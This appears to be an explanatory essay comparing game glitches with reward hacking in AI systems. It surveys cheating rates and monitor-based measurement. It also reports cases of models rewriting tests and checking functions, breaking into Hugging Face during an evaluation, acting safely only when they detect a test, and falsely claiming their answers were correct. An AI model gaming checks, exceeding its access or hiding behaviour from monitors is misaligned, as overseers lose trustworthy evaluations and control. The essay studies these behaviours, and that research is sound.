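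GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, passed 76 percent of the impossible tasks in one version based on repairs to real software. These tasks could be passed only by cheating, whereas ordinary tasks can usually be passed honestly. Hiding the tests from the models brought cheating close to zero, though it also made honest work harder. A stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from over 85 percent to about 1 percent on a set of shorter problems, but it helped much less with repairs to real software.

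EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems, with 26 types of exploit, that the research group built to study how models learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. The models learned to cheat less readily than the group expected. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3, the model family they started with, doesn't carry a tendency to cheat from one coding problem to the next. If so, the model has to find an exploit by chance in each problem before training can reinforce it. When the researchers trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized the tendency much more readily than Qwen 3, so the group switched to them.

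That result shows the limits of describing a learning program as one that keeps whatever behavior scores well. A reward can strengthen only behavior that has already occurred, and two models in the same flawed environment may differ in how often they try an exploit and how widely they apply it afterward.

### How often current models cheat

Tests of current models produce too many runs for people to read, so evaluators use another language model as a monitor. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes such a system in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026). The monitor reads everything a model wrote and did during a test, and marks the run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly forbade. None of the prompts encouraged cheating.

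CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test logs with a similar tool and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model obtains information that reveals the answer. GPT-6 Astra's use of Stardust resembles this. In grader gaming, a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, and the program that deleted the file of correct answers is an early example. During an OpenAI security evaluation, agents went outside the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded in August 2026 that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluators scored the test.

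UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. This holds only if the monitor rarely accuses honest runs. Let p be the true share of runs with cheating, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest runs it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

s · p + f · (1 − p)

If a model cheats in 10 percent of its runs and the monitor catches 80 percent of them with no false alarms, the measured rate is 8 percent, which is too low. But if the model cheats in only 0.8 percent of its runs, and the monitor still catches 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs, the measured rate is about 1.6 percent, twice the true rate. UK AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which matter most for the models that cheat least.

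In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates from its own tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of a model's runs in which it cheated, across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Google made both Gemini models, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its rate. The model with the lowest rate is a newer version of the one that ran Stardust two months earlier, but Gray Swan's scenarios differ too much from a StarCraft tournament to show whether the update changed the model's behavior.

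Very different patterns of cheating can produce the same average. If every scenario contributed the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4 percent, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2's. A model that cheated in one of every 25 runs in every scenario would also have a rate of 4 percent. A developer could repair the one bad scenario in the first case, but would have no particular scenario to start with in the second. Very low and very high averages are more informative. On the same assumption, GPT-6.2 Astra cannot have cheated in more than a fifth of its runs in any one scenario, and Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

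## What glitch categories and discovery rates can predict about AI systems

Gray Swan's percentages describe existing models on tests that somebody has already written. Developers would also like to know what the next model will exploit, and how often. Anyone who hopes to work that out from the history of game exploits is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Glitches and specification gaming come from the same kinds of mistake.
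2. These kinds keep recurring, so a list of past cases covers most future ones.
3. New exploits appear at a rate regular enough to extrapolate.
4. AI systems come across exploits in much the same way as players do.

If all of this were true, a developer could use glitch lists to decide where to look and discovery curves to estimate how much is left to find.

### Comparing the lists of causes

*Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, draws on about 60 collected examples to review why AI systems meet their stated objectives without doing what their designers intended. One cause is a badly designed extra reward, and another is a reward that leaves out a criterion. In one experiment, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead.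 *Super Mario Bros.* has a similar flaw, since it treats any block under Mario's feet as a floor. Both programs check for one sign of what the designers intended, and in both cases something else produced the same sign.

Designers can have people judge the results instead of writing a formula to score them, but the judges can be wrong. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person evaluating it into thinking it had grasped the object.

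Simulator bugs are another cause. A simulated robot learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues consider the bug less important than the designer's false assumption about the simulated physics. The designers of a real traffic system could make the same mistake by assuming its software has no security holes. The last cause is reward tampering, in which a system changes its reward or whatever stores it.

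*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases into four categories by what the model exploits. A model may exploit surface features that raise the score, such as length or flattery; take shortcuts in reasoning, such as guessing an answer and making up the derivation; exploit weaknesses in the judge; or interfere with its environment, for instance by rewriting tests. The paper attributes all four to compression. A single score has to represent many things people want, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Similarly, in the Minus World, the number 36 represented both a blank tile and a destination.

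| Cause of specification gaming | Closest kind of glitch | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| The reward leaves out a criterion | Incomplete comparison, such as the wall jump | Well |
| The system can collect an extra reward again and again | Correct but surprising behavior, such as unlimited coins from Bowser's fire | Well |
| The simulator has a bug | Nearly all the Mario glitches | Well, but the glitch list is far more detailed |
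| The system tampers with its reward | Memory corruption that changes the game mode | Similar result, usually by other means |
| The judge makes mistakes | None | The games keep score without a judge |

If an AI system had been playing, nearly all of the 237 Mario glitches would count as simulator bugs, so the Mario study in effect divides one of DeepMind's causes into 32 categories. Those categories could serve as a checklist for somebody building a physics simulator, but they would be of little use to somebody collecting human comparisons of chatbot answers.

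Reward tampering shows how a glitch list can mislead. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that combines examples from eleven datasets, includes a number puzzle in which the model can open both its solution and the file that tests it. The model replaces the checking function with one that always reports success, which requires no memory error because the model has permission to edit the file. The scheme that Forward and colleagues used puts permission mistakes under security features, a category that contains no Mario glitches. Forward and colleagues expected other games to have some. *EarthBound*, for example, makes its enemies far stronger if it detects an illegal copy. But a tester who set priorities by the Mario counts would have put file permissions last.

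Three of the five forms of reward hacking in *RH-Detect* have no counterpart among the glitches: polishing an answer's style, agreeing with the user, and concealing how the model got a result. All three require someone to impress or mislead. The closest equivalent in speedrunning is a fake video of Barrier Skip, which deceives viewers but doesn't exploit the game itself.

The AI lists also disagree with each other. Krakovna and colleagues count the hovering hand as a problem with human feedback, while Wang and colleagues classify camera tricks under the environment.

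Wang and colleagues also present their four levels as an escalation, in which models exploit surface features, then the judge, and then the environment as training pressure increases. That order is unreliable, since the evolved program that deleted the file of correct answers attacked its environment before language models existed. There is better evidence that milder exploits can lead to more serious ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that trained language models on a series of tasks, each easier to game than the one before. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 percent of cases, but further training did not eliminate it. The review warns that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

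### Removing a class and predicting a case

A glitch category is most useful to somebody who can prevent every glitch in it at once. A limit on the world number would have blocked all the nonexistent worlds of *Super Mario Bros.* Similarly, a developer who makes a test file read-only doesn't have to imagine what a model might write in it.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models submitted code in a structured file that also contained a field for the score. The models learned to change the score instead of solving the task. Developers can prevent every version of this exploit, including versions nobody has seen, by keeping the score out of the model's reach.

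Predicting a particular exploit is much harder. Even in a series of similar games, a list drawn from three of them missed 37 percent of the glitches in the fourth. Broader categories miss fewer glitches but give less specific predictions. In a 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues illustrated specification gaming with a student who gets the right answers by copying another student's homework. Six years later, GPT-6 Astra did much the same when it used somebody else's StarCraft bot in a contest where each entrant supplies its own code. The incident fits the category, but to predict it, a reader of the post would still have had to realize that an entrant could download a strong bot for free.

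### When a proxy can't be gamed

Mathematics offers another way to judge a reward before a system has exploited it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, the reward used in training. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. They call the two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

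J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the total reward a policy earns on average. In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy but makes the real result worse.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning only that room scores higher than cleaning the other two, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. Even though this proxy omits the kitchen, a choice that scores higher on it is never worth less to the owner.

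The last row of this table adds a robot that sometimes acts at random:

| What the robot cleans | Proxy that pays for the attic | Proxy that pays for attic and bedroom | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The kitchen always, the attic nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Even the safer proxy now fails, because it gives more reward to a robot that cleans only the attic than to one that also cleans the kitchen but occasionally skips the attic.

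Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is possible, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This remains true when only policies close to the best proxy score are considered, or when only a little randomness is allowed. But if the list of policies is finite, an unhackable proxy of some other kind always exists.

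The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and actions. Under its very strict definition, a proxy is hackable even if the only better policy is one that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, yet that possibility is enough to make its reward hackable. Like the proofs about Mario levels, the theorem is a reason not to expect a perfect general solution, but it doesn't predict how soon a system will exploit a given reward, or how badly.

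*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behavior before training. The proxy is hackable if maximizing it leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved. By this standard, rewarding a robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe if it used to clean two rooms or fewer on average, because any policy that maximizes the proxy cleans at least those two.

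### Do stronger systems exploit more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for the point at which a flawed reward starts to do harm. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a pandemic, giving insulin, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They then trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain size.

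In one traffic task, the aim was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small neural networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most of the traffic was already on the highway and could go faster, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The results for smaller networks gave little warning of this.

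Pan and colleagues also sorted their nine rewards by type, which allows a small test of whether the type predicts the outcome. Four rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and one of them did harm. Four measured the wrong quantity, and three did harm. The only one that covered too small an area, by monitoring speed just near the merge, also did harm. The type was some guide to the outcome, but nine cases are very few. None of the types covers what happened in *Riverraid*, where some networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible used a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game continues around it.

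These networks were small and specialized, and tests of language models in 2026 gave mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) again found something like a threshold. In its test environment, cheating appeared only in models that had also learned to predict what the grader would accept, as measured by direct questions. Models from three different families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ended up cheating at rates of 45 to 50 percent. A developer who tested for the ability to predict the grader might therefore get some warning.

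*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents. It compares an agent's score on tests the agent can see with its score on uses of the program that the specification implies but those tests don't cover. Both strong and weak models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two scores, but the gap never reached zero.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) suggests how both trends could be real. It tested five models on text-based games with planted, detectable exploits, and most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. A fixed test gets easier as models improve, so a stronger model may have less reason to cheat on it but still cheat as much as its predecessor on harder tasks. This is only a conjecture, since the models in *SpecBench* differ in training as well as ability. If it is right, a falling rate on an old test is weak evidence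 of how much a model will cheat on its next task.

### Forecasting from small tests

A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. A behavior that never appeared in the test can easily appear after release.

Players can count only the glitches they have seen, but researchers can also measure how close a language model comes to a behavior that hasn't appeared yet, because they can give it the same request many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the share of answers that show the behavior. To avoid generating thousands of answers, the researchers usually calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to particular harmful words.

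Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

and they find the constants c and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula is easier to follow if Q is written as a power of ten. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies the exponent by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is three quarters:

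| Number of requests | Q(n) as a power of ten | Chance that the riskiest request produces the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 10^-4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 10^-3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10^-2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10^-1.69 | 1 in 49 |

One test of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average miss, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler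 method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ones.

The method could probably forecast a known kind of cheating, such as overwriting a test file. But it assumes that the test requests and later requests come from the same source, which may not hold for cheating because it depends on how hard the tasks are. The same concern applies to the chess experiment in which o1-preview overwrote the position of the pieces. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* concludes that this experiment measured specification gaming reasonably well, but is more cautious about how far the result extends to other situations.

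None of the simulated users in the experiments on dangerous substances studied a refusal and then tried something else, as threecreepio did for seven months with the enemies in the Minus World. Somebody also has to describe a behavior before anyone can measure its probability, so the ten riskiest requests for one behavior contain no information about an exploit that nobody has thought of.

Agents with memory cause a further difficulty. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a model that remembered its earlier games tended to keep cheating once it had started. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of starting to cheat in each of 100 runs. On average, it will cheat in one run if the runs are independent, but in about 37 if it keeps cheating in every run after the first time.

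### When the count changes what it counts

All these forecasts depend on someone noticing the behavior. In one experiment that IBM Research describes, researchers gave models harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. The models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested ordinary use, so counting failures in the test would have made them look safe. In another experiment, models had to report whether their answers were correct. When audits were rare, they learned to claim that their answers were correct whether or not they were.

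Training a model against a monitor may change the model so that the monitor detects less of its cheating. Glitch lists are also incomplete, but recording a glitch doesn't change the game cartridge. A fall in detected cheating can therefore mean that the model cheats less, that its cheating has become harder to detect, or both. To tell these apart, developers need a check that isn't used in training and doesn't rely on the model's own reports, such as comparing the files before and after a run.

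### Where players and AI systems differ

Players use a great deal of knowledge from outside the game. They read disassemblies, watch the console's memory and look up how the graphics chip works. A program that learns by playing may see only the picture and the score, but it can still find exploits, as the *Q\*bert* network did. Outside knowledge mainly affects which exploits a player or program can find. Random button presses, for example, would have been very unlikely to lead anyone to the Mario exploit of 2026. Language models have much more of this knowledge than the *Q\*bert* network had. The models that overwrote the chess position already knew how chess programs store positions, so in this respect they resemble speedrunners more than earlier game-playing programs did.

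A more serious difference is that a cartridge stays the same, while AI companies replace their models every few months and keep giving them new tasks, so a discovery curve for one model can't continue smoothly into the next. Some exploits do carry over, though, as players' tricks do between Zelda games. According to IBM Research, models that had learned one exploit often found others faster, and a model trained on the output of a cheating model cheated more. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how this can happen by accident. It collected solutions from a leading model to train another and kept those that passed the tests. In 1.2 percent of them, the leading model had cheated unprompted.

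A neural network corresponds to the player of a game, and its task corresponds to the cartridge. Nobody can read the network the way doppelganger read *Super Mario Bros.*, just as nobody can read a speedrunner's brain, but a developer can usually inspect and repair the source code of the task's simulator, tests and reward. The comparison with games is much weaker when a second neural network does the scoring, because that network has no table lookup to find and no single line where a programmer could add a check.

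Finally, speedrunners look for glitches on purpose, while training can produce exploits without any such purpose because it strengthens whatever scores well. In two of the four test environments that IBM Research describes, models hit on the exploit by chance, received a reward and then used it more and more. Current models may be more like players than this suggests. *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploits a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points. Speedrunners similarly leave out tricks they think moderators will reject. If models make similar choices, their cheating rate in tests they recognize as tests could be a poor estimate of the rate elsewhere.

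### A tool for ruining speedruns

*Speedrun ruiner research idea* suggests building software that watches the memory of any game, detects glitches and blocks them. It argues that a tool that worked on games in general would probably also work fairly well on the environments in which developers train AI systems, at least for systems below superhuman ability. Speedrunners would be good opponents to test the tool against because they are clever and highly motivated.

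The proposal includes a scoring rule:

- The tool gains 10 points for each glitch it blocks, multiplied by the glitch's importance.
- It loses 5 points, multiplied by the benefit to the player, when it blocks play that is unusually clever but legitimate.
- It loses points if people have to record many hours of normal play to train it.
- It gets a score of -1 if it makes the game unplayable.

To account for lag, the rule as written also multiplies the score by the proportion of frames dropped. A tool that dropped no frames would then score zero, so the author presumably meant the proportion kept. The author posted the idea 20 minutes after having it, and gave a 25 percent chance that anyone could build a general tool and a 50 percent chance that its methods would transfer well to AI training, which multiply to about one chance in eight.

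When a commenter called the tool close to impossible, the author suggested finding where a game stores the player's position, score and inventory and watching for sudden changes. This method would catch Mario moving at 262,144 units per frame, but it would also have to account for ordinary warp pipes, which are supposed to move him across the map. It would probably miss Barrier Skip, in which Link walks across the bridge at normal speed and the only thing wrong is that the barrier never loaded.

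In another reply, a commenter questioned whether the tool adds anything. It would work only if training on human feedback can teach a program to recognize a glitch, and in that case developers could use the feedback to train the AI system directly. The author accepted that this might be right but defended the idea as one more safeguard that would take few resources and have different weaknesses from the others.

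A further objection is that people want some exploits. One commenter gives the example of virtual worlds, which produce experiences by cutting the senses off from reality. The commenter thinks the future would be much poorer without them, even though they look like cheating. The commenter also fears that a very powerful system with such a filter could rule them out forever. The author replied that the tool was not meant for systems that powerful.

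The same problem comes up with much weaker systems. Krakovna and colleagues describe a range of unexpected solutions, with the flipped Lego block at one end and move 37 at the other. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, and the move astonished human experts and helped AlphaGo win. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. A tool that had learned from ordinary games of Go might well have flagged move 37 as a malfunction. The rules of Go at least establish that the move was legal, but such a tool could not have determined from the code of *Street Fighter II* whether to block combos, because that depended on whether Capcom wanted to keep them.
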